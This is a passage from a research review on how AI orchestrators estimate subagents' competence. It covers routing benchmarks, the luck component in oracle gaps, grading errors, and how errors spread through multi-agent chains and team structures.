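These plans were meant to let subagents work in parallel and to keep long search results away from the main agent, not to find the candidate most likely to succeed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of accurate competence estimates. It does show that a plan can be ideal for speed and still be a poor choice when the user cares mainly about cost.

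Some apparent benefits of delegation also have nothing to do with subagents. Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which a model did better with the option to delegate than without it. In 305 of them, it solved the task without delegating.

### Assigning work and combining the results

In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator cannot use tools or solve the task itself, so it has to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool. The benchmark has 400 examples of eight kinds of task, including finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey. Of the ten models tested as orchestrators, GPT-5.4 did best, with an average score of 50.5%, while the strongest model in the pool averaged 24.4% working alone.

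Information about peers seemed more useful in a study by Gao and colleagues than in *DecisionBench*. They extracted three kinds of advice from GPT-5.4's past runs for its prompt: general workflows, practical tricks and profiles of how each subagent model had performed. On four kinds of task, removing the performance profiles lowered the average score by 2.5 points, more than removing the tricks (1.8) or the workflows (1.2).

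The likely reason is that every task in *SwarmBench* depends on delegation, so a better choice of model has more opportunities to affect the result. The evidence is modest, because there were only 50 examples of each kind of task and GPT-5.4's advice came from runs on the same benchmark. Still, when Gao and colleagues gave that advice to four other orchestrators, scores rose in 14 of 16 comparisons.

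Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split the job, assigned the subtasks and combined the results. Combining consistently received lower grades than the other two, and weaker models found it especially hard. The gap was largest in long surveys and broad web searches, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial results into one consistent answer. Current models therefore seem better at delegating work than at combining the results.

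Those grades depend on one language model's opinion, but actual outcomes in *MS-Eval* offer them some support. *MS-Eval* includes tasks that a model solved alone but failed when it could delegate. In more than half of these tasks, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result.

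## How much of an agent's success can be known before it starts

Routers, bids and an orchestrator's own judgement all rely on forecasting which agent will succeed, while cascades rely on it much less. The case for predicting an agent's success instead of letting it try the task therefore depends on how much can be known in advance.

Researchers often measure how predictable an agent's success is by comparing a router with an *oracle*, an imaginary delegator that knows in advance which candidate will succeed. The gap between their scores looks like the gain that better prediction could bring. Routers have largely stopped closing this gap, and researchers disagree about how much of it any router could close.

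### Routers that score about the same

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten routers using about 390,000 graded answers collected from 33 models on 21 datasets. The leading routers scored about the same, even though one of them only groups similar questions and looks up the best models for each group. Several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat always calling the model with the best average score.

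The leading routers also scored close to a simple table that assigns each dataset to the model that does best on it. This suggests that they mostly learn broad distinctions, such as mathematics versus code. They did badly on questions that few models could answer. When at most three of 20 small models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct model only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

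*The Routing Plateau* found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five routers differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, while the best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup came second on average, consistent with Li's 2025 findings.

*The Routing Plateau*'s explanation is that routers learn which models are strong overall but not which will succeed on a particular question. On questions that few models could answer, routers kept choosing the generally strong models, although the right answers came from across the pool. These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but 53% to 81% of the gap. Good routers could disagree on up to 70% of the questions and still score similarly, because each gained about as many right answers from the disagreements as it lost.

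Training the routers on 13 times as much data, with a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, raised their accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points and left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup, given the same data and encoder but no fine-tuning, matched the routers' average accuracy.

### Luck in the oracle's score

Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time, independently, and a benchmark records one answer from each. The oracle gets credit if either answer is right, which happens 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. A delegator that has to pick one model before seeing an answer will be right 50% of the time, whatever information it has about them. The 25-point gap comes from luck, so no delegator can close it. With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, the oracle scores 65% and the best possible choice scores 10%.

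Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, splits the gap into two parts. If p_m is model m's chance of answering a question correctly, the most a delegator can achieve with one call is the largest p_m, which Chen calls the ceiling. The chance that at least one model is right, if their answers are independent, is 1 − Π(1 − p_m), where Π means multiplying over all the models. Then

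oracle − router = (ceiling − router) + (oracle − ceiling).

Better prediction can reduce only the first part. Gaining the second part requires several attempts and a way to recognise the right answer, as in a cascade. The attempts can all come from the same model. In the example, running one model twice with a perfect checker would also give 75%.

Chen estimated the second part using 11 small open models, each of which answered every question 30 times. The estimates were 0.37 points on school mathematics, 3.54 on competition mathematics and 5.10 on graduate-level science. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, so a higher temperature could give larger figures.

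Stronger models left less to gain from choosing among models or their answers. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three newer models 30 times each on the same 500 competition problems. Nemotron Nano, a small reasoning model, answered 96.1% correctly alone. Picking the model with the highest success rate on each problem raised that to 97.4%, and running all three models and keeping any right answer raised it to 98.0%. Running Nano three times did practically as well as running all three models.

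Knowing the success rates perfectly would therefore have added about 1.3 points. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Chen chose the best model for each problem using the same answers that measured its success. An oracle based on one answer per model would be even less reliable. For one pair of models, its score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answers it used, although choosing correctly between the two added only 0.6 points.

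In another test, luck could account for most of an oracle router's advantage over the best fixed choice of model. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) used 16 answers per model on 240 geometry problems to measure how often each approach chose a model with at least a 10% success rate on the problem. The oracle's advantage was 11.3 percentage points, but random variation alone would have produced an average of 9.6.

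### Evidence that models' strengths differ

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, found a much larger gap after correcting for luck. They ran 21 models ten times each on tasks from 16 benchmarks and estimated how much the oracle's score would fall with unlimited runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of agent tasks carried out through a command line, shown separately:

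| Strategy | Average of 16 benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4 | 40.8 |
| Best model for each task, corrected for luck | 88.8 | 49.0 |
| All models once, keeping any right answer | 91.7 | 57.4 |

The correction lowered the oracle's average by only 0.6 points, so the 6.4-point advantage over the best single model seems mostly real. However, most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers. Ten runs are also few for this kind of correction, since the researchers' simulations suggest that the bias starts to shrink predictably only after about 50.

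*The Routing Plateau* also tested for luck by counting a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. About 93% of the gap remained. This is weaker evidence against luck than it seems, because the test treats a model that is right six times out of ten as always right and gives the oracle full credit for choosing it.

A real difference between models may still be unpredictable. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle gap shows that models get different questions right, but doesn't show that any rule could choose between the models beforehand. A router's failure doesn't prove that no rule could, since another method or source of information might succeed.

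### How much a table of task types explains

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested 14 current models on 294 questions of seven types, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness, but 5.4% of the results still changed.

Lee then counted an answer as right only if the model got it right both times. Claude Opus 5, the best single model by this measure, got 245 questions right, while the oracle got 274. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions between them, and choosing separately for each language recovered two more. A more sophisticated router could gain only the remaining six, which is a smaller share of the questions than the share of results that had changed between runs.

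Models chosen with a simplified version of this table, which used the cheaper model when the more accurate one varied between runs, answered 262 questions for $3.33, while Opus answered 245 for $7.69. A table like this is a sensible first step for a delegator with limited data.

The share that task type explains is uncertain, because Lee chose the best model for each type using the same 42 questions that measured its success. Some of those models probably won by luck and would do worse on new questions. Each type also came from a single source, so Lee may have matched models to a dataset's format as much as to a skill. Fowler and colleagues' gap, by contrast, lies within individual benchmarks, so a table that assigns one model to each benchmark can't recover it. Their models were mostly older and made more mistakes, so choosing the right model could avoid more of them.

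### Errors in the grading

Grading errors can also make the gap wrong. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) used one of four Gemma 4 models to grade more than 206,000 answers from all four. For two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, they also compared the answers with the official key.

The judge underestimated the largest model's lead over the smallest on general knowledge questions, putting it at 15.9 points when it was 28.9 based on the answer key. On medical questions, it overestimated the lead, at 50.7 points instead of 40.4. The judge often gave larger models credit for confident medical prose that ended in the wrong answer, and marked down terse answers that were right.

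Length limits cut off 65% of the general knowledge answers and 57% of the medical ones. A model that had worked out the answer but not yet stated it could therefore look incapable. Answers in the wrong format caused a similar problem, especially for the smallest model. The grading program could not read 12.4% of that model's general knowledge answers, compared with 5.4% of the largest model's.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of the gain from routing are substantially inflated, but their figures show errors in both directions. Faulty grading made the benefit of a larger model look too small on one exam and too large on the other. A delegator that keeps records of its subagents can make the same mistakes, such as logging a timeout as a lack of skill.

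### Routing collapse

Some routers send almost every prompt to the same model, a failure known as *routing collapse*. In Garg and Sagtani's training data, the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of prompts. Standard routers learned to choose it every time, which is about 79% accurate on that data but uses no information about the prompt. The same thing happened when Garg and Sagtani replaced the information about each prompt with random features.

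Routers can also default to the most expensive model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Lai and Ye found this in several routers that predict a score for each model. Suppose a cheap model and an expensive one both have a 0.90 chance of success, but the router predicts 0.90 for the cheap model and 0.91 for the expensive one. If it picks the highest score within its budget, it chooses the expensive model, which costs more but is no more likely to succeed. The problem gets worse as the budget grows, because the router can then choose more expensive models.

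The decision rule that subtracts cost from expected value is less vulnerable to small prediction errors. If a correct result is worth 10 and the expensive model costs 2 more, the router should choose that model only when its predicted chance of success is at least 0.20 higher, so an error of 0.01 rarely changes the choice.

In *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026), Lai and Ye instead train a router to rank the models and choose the cheaper one when it is equally good. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) reduces noise in the training data by averaging results over groups of similar questions. Better rankings may save money, but they haven't clearly improved accuracy. In the comparison of 21 routers, Lai and Ye's method averaged 76.8%, compared with 77.0% for nearest-neighbour lookup.

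### Difficulty and relative advantage

An estimator can identify tasks that are hard for every candidate without helping a delegator choose between candidates. Suppose two candidates each succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half the tasks are hard. An estimator that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.88 for each candidate, but it gives the delegator no reason to prefer one over the other.

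Knowing a task's difficulty still helps when one candidate is stronger at everything, or when the delegator can split hard tasks or check them carefully. It helps much less when the candidates have different strengths.

*The Routing Plateau* measured relative advantage by pairing models that answered a question correctly with models that answered it wrongly. Nearest-neighbour lookup scored the correct model higher in 67% to 89% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, and trained routers did about as well. Part of this accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the question, because always ranking the generally stronger model first would also beat guessing.

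Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off*, tested both kinds of prediction using gpt-oss-120b throughout. The model attempted each of 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways: one direct attempt, repeated self-correction, a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and a group discussion among several agents.

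The model was good at predicting whether its direct attempt would fail. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 before the attempt, measured on a smaller test set, and 0.88 after it had seen its answer. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the later estimates could identify problems that needed a particular kind of collaboration. The estimates' average precision (roughly the share of flagged problems that belong in the group, averaged over cutoffs) was 0.17 for problems that needed the team and 0.10 for those that only the discussion solved, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for random flagging.

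These scores are low partly because such problems were rare. The AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.76, so the estimates contained some useful information. They were also estimates of failure, and a model might do better if someone asked it directly which method to use. Yang and colleagues tried this too, on 423 test problems:

| Policy | Solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always one direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
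| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Self-correct if confidence is below 70% | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Model chooses the method | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Model chooses, given costs and examples | 78.3% | 88,600 |
| Always hold a discussion | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 101,100 |

When the model chose the method, it solved fewer problems and used more tokens than when it always self-corrected. Even the confidence rule saved only about 5% of the tokens compared with always self-correcting, although confidence was a good indicator of failure. The oracle solved more problems than always using discussion, with a sixth of the tokens, so the potential saving is large. Some of that saving may be luck, because each method ran only once on each problem.

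### From single questions to agent tasks

Most of these results come from short questions with one right answer. Agent tasks may be harder to forecast, because a small random choice early in a run can change the rest of it. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If a single mistake makes the task fail, the agent's chance of success is 0.98^30 ≈ 0.55. A delegator who knew this probability exactly still couldn't tell whether the next attempt would succeed.

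Fowler and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench are consistent with this. Choosing the best model for each task added 8.2 points to the best single model's score, and running all the models and keeping any success added another 8.4. Across all 16 benchmarks, the added gain from running all the models was less than half the gain from choosing the best one for each task. Repeated attempts therefore seem relatively more valuable on these agent tasks, although running every model cost $12.29 per task, compared with $2.61 for the best one. Fowler and colleagues kept the same model throughout each run, so they may have missed gains from switching models partway.

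Other evidence on agents is mixed. Forecasts for SWE-Bench tasks were no better than forecasts that ignored the task, but human estimates of how long a bug would take to fix helped predict which tasks a small coding model could solve.

An orchestrator can make success easier to predict by keeping subtasks short and running a brief trial first. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving routers part of a model's attempt, which may reveal problems that aren't apparent from the text of the task. The delegator could then stop a failing attempt after a few steps instead of running it to the end.

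### What would settle the question

Researchers need to run each model several times on the same task to separate skill from luck. If two models both succeed half the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 22 percentage points with 10 runs each and 10 points with 50. But at $600 for one pass through SWE-Bench Verified, running ten models 50 times each would cost $300,000.

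A cheaper test needs only two runs per model, which would cost $12,000 for ten models. Researchers can choose the best model for each task from the first run and measure its success on the second. In the example with two models that each succeed half the time, this correctly gives 50% instead of the oracle's 75%. The test tends to underestimate what perfect knowledge could achieve, because one run is a poor guide to which model is best. But any advantage over the best single model, across enough tasks, would be good evidence that the models differ in ways that last beyond one run.

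The tasks should also include types the router has never seen. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, removed one family of questions at a time from the training data and tested routers on that family. On a score that combines quality and cost, nearest-neighbour lookup averaged 0.662 on one benchmark and 0.753 on another, slightly below the best single model on both. When a question's own family was missing, most of its neighbours came from one other family, which was rarely the best guide to choosing a model.

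Torti and colleagues then replaced the ordinary embeddings with the internal state of a small Qwen model as it processed each question. The same lookup method's scores rose to 0.701 and 0.773, above those of the best single model on both benchmarks. The plateau may therefore depend partly on how routers represent a task, and a question's text may contain more useful information than most routers extract.

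Routers need a similar test on new models. Researchers could leave one model out of the training data, give the router a few of that model's results, and check whether the router predicts the model's success on individual tasks better than its average on each type of task does. If it doesn't, the router has learned nothing about which individual tasks suit the new model.

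## What wrong competence estimates cost further down the chain

A delegator often has to act on a wrong estimate of another agent's competence. In a single decision, the error does no harm unless it moves the estimate across the threshold for delegating. The error does more harm in a job with several dependent steps, because the delegator may repeat it at every step and the steps' success rates multiply.

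Suppose a job has five steps, each of which must succeed, and failures are independent. If the delegator estimates that each subagent succeeds 95% of the time, it will expect the whole job to succeed 0.95^5 = 77% of the time. If the true rate is 85%, the job will succeed 0.85^5 = 44% of the time. An error of ten percentage points per step becomes an error of 33 points for the whole job. Over ten steps, the delegator would expect 60% and get 20%.

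Checking results can prevent most of these failures. Suppose the delegator tests each result with a check that catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work. When the check catches a failure, the subagent tries once more with the same chance of success. A subagent that succeeds 85% of the time on a single try then completes the step with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.952.

| Subagents' success rate | Job succeeds without checks | Job succeeds with checks |
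|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 94% |
| 85% | 44% | 78% |

But the delegator uses its own estimate to decide whether to check. Suppose the finished job is worth 10, and the checks and retries cost 2.5 in total. A delegator that believes the rate is 95% expects checking to raise the chance of finishing the job by 17 percentage points, worth 1.7, so it skips the checks. At the true rate of 85%, checking would have raised that chance by 34 points, worth 3.4, so the delegator loses about 0.9 per job.

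The same belief can lead the delegating agent to accept a job it should refuse. If the subagents cost 5 in total, the agent expects the unchecked job to earn 7.7 − 5 = 2.7 on average, but the job actually loses an average of 0.6.

Underestimating subagents also causes losses. If they succeed on 95% of steps but the delegator believes 85%, it pays 2.5 for checks worth 1.7. The low estimate may also lead the delegator to do the work itself. If it succeeds on 90% of steps and costs the same as the subagents, it would finish 59% of jobs, while the subagents would have finished 77%.

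### Failures that a retry cannot fix

The 78% figure holds only if a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. But a subagent that averages 85% might fail the same 15% of tasks every time, which would make retries useless. If retries were useless after half of the failures, all five checked steps would succeed only 59% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes agents that fail unpredictably from agents that always fail the same tasks. It runs each task several times and averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. An agent with an 85% chance of solving every task scores 0.49, while an agent that always solves 85% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Retrying failed tasks helps only the first agent, even though the second is more consistent.

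Retries also fail when the problem lies in what the subagent received. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) inserted five kinds of fault into chains of arithmetic steps and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 30 times on each. When a tool failed, the model did the sum by hand and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting outputs from other agents or an action taken too early, and retrying only reproduced the error.

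With ambiguous instructions included, these errors also corrupted an average of 0.9 later steps in three-step chains and 4.7 in seven-step chains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this increase is partly built in, because each step uses the previous step's number. A single model also played every agent in the chain.

In another of their tests, a model that had the correct earlier value and permission to fix anything inconsistent with it recovered from 67% of the faults that retries could not fix. Without that value, it recovered from 8%. Asking the next agent to watch for mistakes may therefore achieve little unless it has something reliable to compare the work with.

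*OrchestraBench* was partly a response to silent misrouting, where the wrong choice of agent or method still produces a plausible answer. In its routing test, a router chooses among four actions, such as calling a tool or splitting the task, for each of 26 tasks. A router that relied on keywords and flags was right on all 16 tasks whose flags matched the request, but on none of the 10 whose flags were missing or misleading. Claude was right on all 26. The test ends once the router has chosen, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong choice would spread or how much damage it would do.

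Some chains reduce errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had up to three models answer a factual prompt in turn, each seeing the prompt and all earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later models removed some true claims along with the false ones. Each model could start again from the original prompt, which isn't possible when a step depends on a file or a number that only the previous agent produced.

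### Choosing the highest estimate

A delegator that picks the agent with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overrated, because that agent is most likely to have been lucky. Errors in the estimates therefore matter more than they would if the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

If ten agents all have a true success rate of 0.70 and the delegator tests each on 20 tasks, the best score will average about 0.85. With 100 agents, it will average 0.93. The same effect inflated the estimated ceiling in *DecisionBench*.

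Picking the "best" agent does no harm here, since all ten are equally good, but the delegator will then trust it too much. If it fills five steps with agents chosen this way, it will expect the job to succeed 44% of the time, when the true figure is 0.70^5 = 17%, and it will check their work less than it should.

When the agents differ, testing them is useful, but the delegator will overestimate the gain. If their true success rates have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the top scorer among ten agents will score about 0.87 on average, but its true rate will average about 0.73. Choosing that agent therefore gains about three percentage points, while a delegator who trusts the score would expect 17.

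The beta formula for reputation reduces the problem only a little. For an agent with 17 successes in 20 tasks, it lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.82. A delegator that knows how similar the agents are can instead move each score towards the group's average. It can also test the top-scoring agent on 20 new tasks and rely only on that result.

### Failures that agents share

Instead of checking each result, a delegator can give the same step to three agents and take a majority vote. If each succeeds 85% of the time and they fail independently, the vote is right 94% of the time. The benefit shrinks when failures have a common cause, such as the same gap in training data or the same misleading document. The table assumes that a common cause makes all three agents fail together:

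| Share of each agent's failures with a common cause | One step succeeds | Five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 73% |
| Half | 91% | 62% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

A delegator that gives the same subtask to three agents, wrongly assuming that they fail independently, pays three times as much for the work and still overestimates its reliability. Agents built on the same model, or on closely related models, seem the most likely to fail together. An orchestrator that favours models from its own vendor could therefore reduce the protection it gets from using several agents.

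Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested a vote in a pipeline that reads chemical hazard statements from a regulator's web pages. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model each read the pages for nine substances ten times. On substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69, Qwen in 30 of 70, and the vote in 1 of 70.

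Tunctürk and colleagues used the models' separate results to estimate that the vote would fail between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time. The range for GPT-5-mini alone was 0.05% to 3.6%. Voting protected the pipeline from its weakest model, but was not clearly better than using the strongest one, since two weaker models can outvote it. The program that combines the answers can also fail, and if it did so 5% of the time, the vote would be barely better than Gemini alone.

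Shared failures had little effect on the calculation, raising the upper estimate from 6.2% with no common cause to 7.2% with the maximum. But the method defines the common cause as a share of the strongest model's failures, and that model hardly ever failed. Shared failures could affect three equally good models much more. The evidence is also limited because it covers only nine substances. When the calculation treats each substance as one test, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlap.

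Agents can also fail together when they all receive the same error from an earlier step, and voting can't remove that error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added factual errors to Wikipedia-based questions in six multi-agent workflows. When the error reached one agent, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached every agent through the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Even the model that scored highest without errors lost 21 to 33 points. A delegator that can make only a few checks should probably start with whatever all the subagents will read.

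### Subagents that delegate again

If agent A delegates a task to B and B passes it on to C, A's estimate of B's competence includes B's estimate of C's, whether or not A knows that C exists.

Suppose agent A delegates tasks to B, which does half of them itself, succeeding 95% of the time, and passes the rest to C, which succeeds 85% of the time. After 100 tasks, B's success rate in A's log is 90%. B then replaces C with a cheaper agent, D, which it believes is just as good. If D succeeds only 55% of the time, B's overall rate drops to 75%, although B's own skill hasn't changed. If a job needs five subagents to succeed in sequence, and each has dropped from 90% to 75% in this way, A expects 59% of jobs to succeed but only 24% do. Ten tasks after the switch, B's average in A's log will still be about 89%.

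A could require B to name the agent that did each task, so that A can keep a separate record for each agent. A could also forbid B from delegating further, but would then lose access to any specialists B knows about.

Each handover also requires new instructions, which can change the task. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a user who asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked its subagent for the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. An orchestrator that logged this as the subagent's failure would lower its estimate of a competent agent and write its next instructions just as badly.

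*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses 1,012 annotated runs from five multi-agent systems to estimate how often such misunderstandings happen. If each brief has an independent probability q of being misunderstood, the chance of at least one misunderstanding in h handovers is 1 − (1 − q)^h. After allowing for each system's baseline, the paper estimates q at 0.061, or about one brief in sixteen. At that rate, 59% of runs with 14 handovers, the median in one of the systems, would contain at least one misunderstanding.

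Information also gets lost on the way back up. He estimated that a summary keeps a single finding 57.1% of the time. Multiplying that by the 93.9% chance that the brief was understood gives 53.6%, the share of findings that each added layer of agents keeps. Two added layers would keep 29%.

The true losses are probably smaller. The calculation treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the subagent may still find something useful. The 57.1% also comes from how often a research agent mentioned a search result in its next step. An agent that doesn't mention a result may have judged it irrelevant, or may return to it later.

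*AgentCollabBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking marked pieces of information through teams of agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, 96% to 100% of the marked pieces survived when agents could send messages directly to whoever needed them. In a branching tree, 78% survived, and in a structure where several lines of work converged, only 50% did. Agents deep in a hierarchy may therefore look less competent than they are, because part of what they find never reaches the delegator.

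### Predicting how far an error will spread

A delegator that could predict where errors spread would know which subagents need the most accurate competence estimates. Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA to make this prediction. They ran a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another language model then scored how much the error changed each agent's input and output.

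From these pairs, REPA learns two things about each agent, namely how errors from earlier agents combine in its input, and how strongly its output reacts. For an agent v, the second part is

change in output = M_v × change in input,

where M_v is a table of weights, because one kind of error can turn into another. With only one kind, M_v is a single number. If three agents in a row have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the original error reaches the end. The middle agent stops the most.

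REPA was good at ranking situations by how much an inserted error would change the final answer. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error. On ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark Yu and colleagues created with 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question sets, the average correlation was 0.81. REPA predicted the size of the change much less reliably, with average errors between 0.02 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

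The rankings were useful for choosing which agent to repair. In one test, the researchers disabled some agents' roles and then repaired only one agent per workflow. Repairing the one that REPA selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. However, REPA's output describes how an error affects the answer, so a delegator can't use it as an estimate of a subagent's chance of success. REPA also needs about 100 paired runs per agent, which is practical for a fixed workflow but not for a team that an orchestrator assembles for one job.

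Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the record of a finished run and estimate which agents were probably wrong. Their method, IE-Prop, computes the risk that agent v made an error as

r_v = σ(b_v + Σ_p [(1 − r_p)·δ⁰ + r_p·δ¹]).

Here b_v reflects signs of uncertainty in the agent's own answer, and r_p is the estimated risk for each agent p that sent it a message. From each exchange, the method predicts two effects, δ⁰ if the sender was right and δ¹ if it was wrong. A negative δ¹ means the receiver probably noticed the sender's mistake and corrected it.

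For example, if b_v = −1, the receiver's risk on its own is 27%. With δ⁰ = −0.5 and δ¹ = 1.5, a sender with a 20% risk lowers that to 25%, and a sender with an 80% risk raises it to 52%.

On school mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop's AUROC for the last agent's answer was about 0.05 higher than that of an estimator that read only the last agent's text. When agents worked in sequence, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655 across three question sets, which is still modest. The tests used Qwen models with at most four billion parameters. IE-Prop needs the finished answers, so it can help a delegator decide what to recheck but not which subagent to give the job to.

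### Team structure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, produced the best-known figures on how errors grow in different kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, giving every structure the same tools and the same overall budget:

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
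| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between subagents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents that work separately | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |

The amplification column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for separate agents does not mean that they produce 17 times as many wrong results. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the success rates in the table, it is 1.18 for separate agents and about 1 for the other teams. The amplification factor on its own also did not predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues included the other measures of coordination in their statistical model.

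A theoretical result from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps explain the difference. If n agents work on separate subtasks and any error ruins the job, the job fails at most n times as often as a single agent does. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so the 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failure rates.

The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, an orchestrator with subagents scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The design also put the separate agents at a disadvantage, because it combined their answers without comparing them first.

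No one seems to have directly replicated the amplification figures, and later findings conflict on whether a central agent contains errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors as an infection and finds that they spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs that inserted faults into agents' messages. Flat teams completed 53% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%, because only the flat teams had another route for the correct information to arrive. In the same experiment, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign.

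These results are compatible if a hub's effect depends on whether it catches errors or passes them on. The orchestrator's competence at catching errors would then matter more than the team's structure. Differences between runs may also explain part of the disagreement. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of eight coding agents edited an average of 18.0 files per run in one session and 4.3 in another, under the same settings.

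### Separating belief from competence

To measure the harm a wrong estimate does, an experiment has to change the delegator's estimate of a subagent's competence while the subagent's true competence stays the same. The main studies of error propagation don't do this. REPA and *OrchestraBench* insert errors into the work, IE-Prop and the voting study estimate risk from recorded results, and Kim and colleagues change the team's structure.

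*DecisionBench* came closer to testing the effect of wrong estimates, because it varied what orchestrators could read about the same ten peers. But it did not give them estimates with a known error, and the orchestrators delegated too rarely for the effect on quality to show.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* distinguishes the effects of underestimating and overestimating an AI, but only in its mathematical model of a human worker. In one case, the AI's true success rate is 0.65 and the worker believes it is 0.60. This underestimate makes harmful over-delegation less common, but it also loses some of the gains from using the AI. Overestimating the AI makes work quality fall under a wider range of conditions. The model has only one worker and one AI, so it doesn't cover how errors spread down a chain of agents.

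Experiments have varied how credible a source appears to a language model, but they did not involve delegation. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time, and 23.5% of the time when a label said the majority held a safety credential. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed answers to friends, experts or other language models. The answers were right half the time under every label, so the labels carried no information. An experiment on delegation could also use uninformative labels.

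Such an experiment might use a five-step job with results that a program can check. The researchers would keep the subagents fixed and first run them many times to confirm that each succeeds on about 85% of steps. They would then tell the orchestrator that the rate is 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, chosen at random. For each step, the orchestrator could do the work itself, delegate it, or delegate it and pay to have the result checked. The researchers would record the orchestrator's choices, the final success rate and the total cost.

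If the orchestrator acts on the stated rate, it will stop checking when that rate rises from 85% to 95%, and by the arithmetic above, success should fall from 78% to 44%. About 30 jobs per group would usually be enough to detect a drop that large, but detecting a ten-point drop would take about 300 per group.

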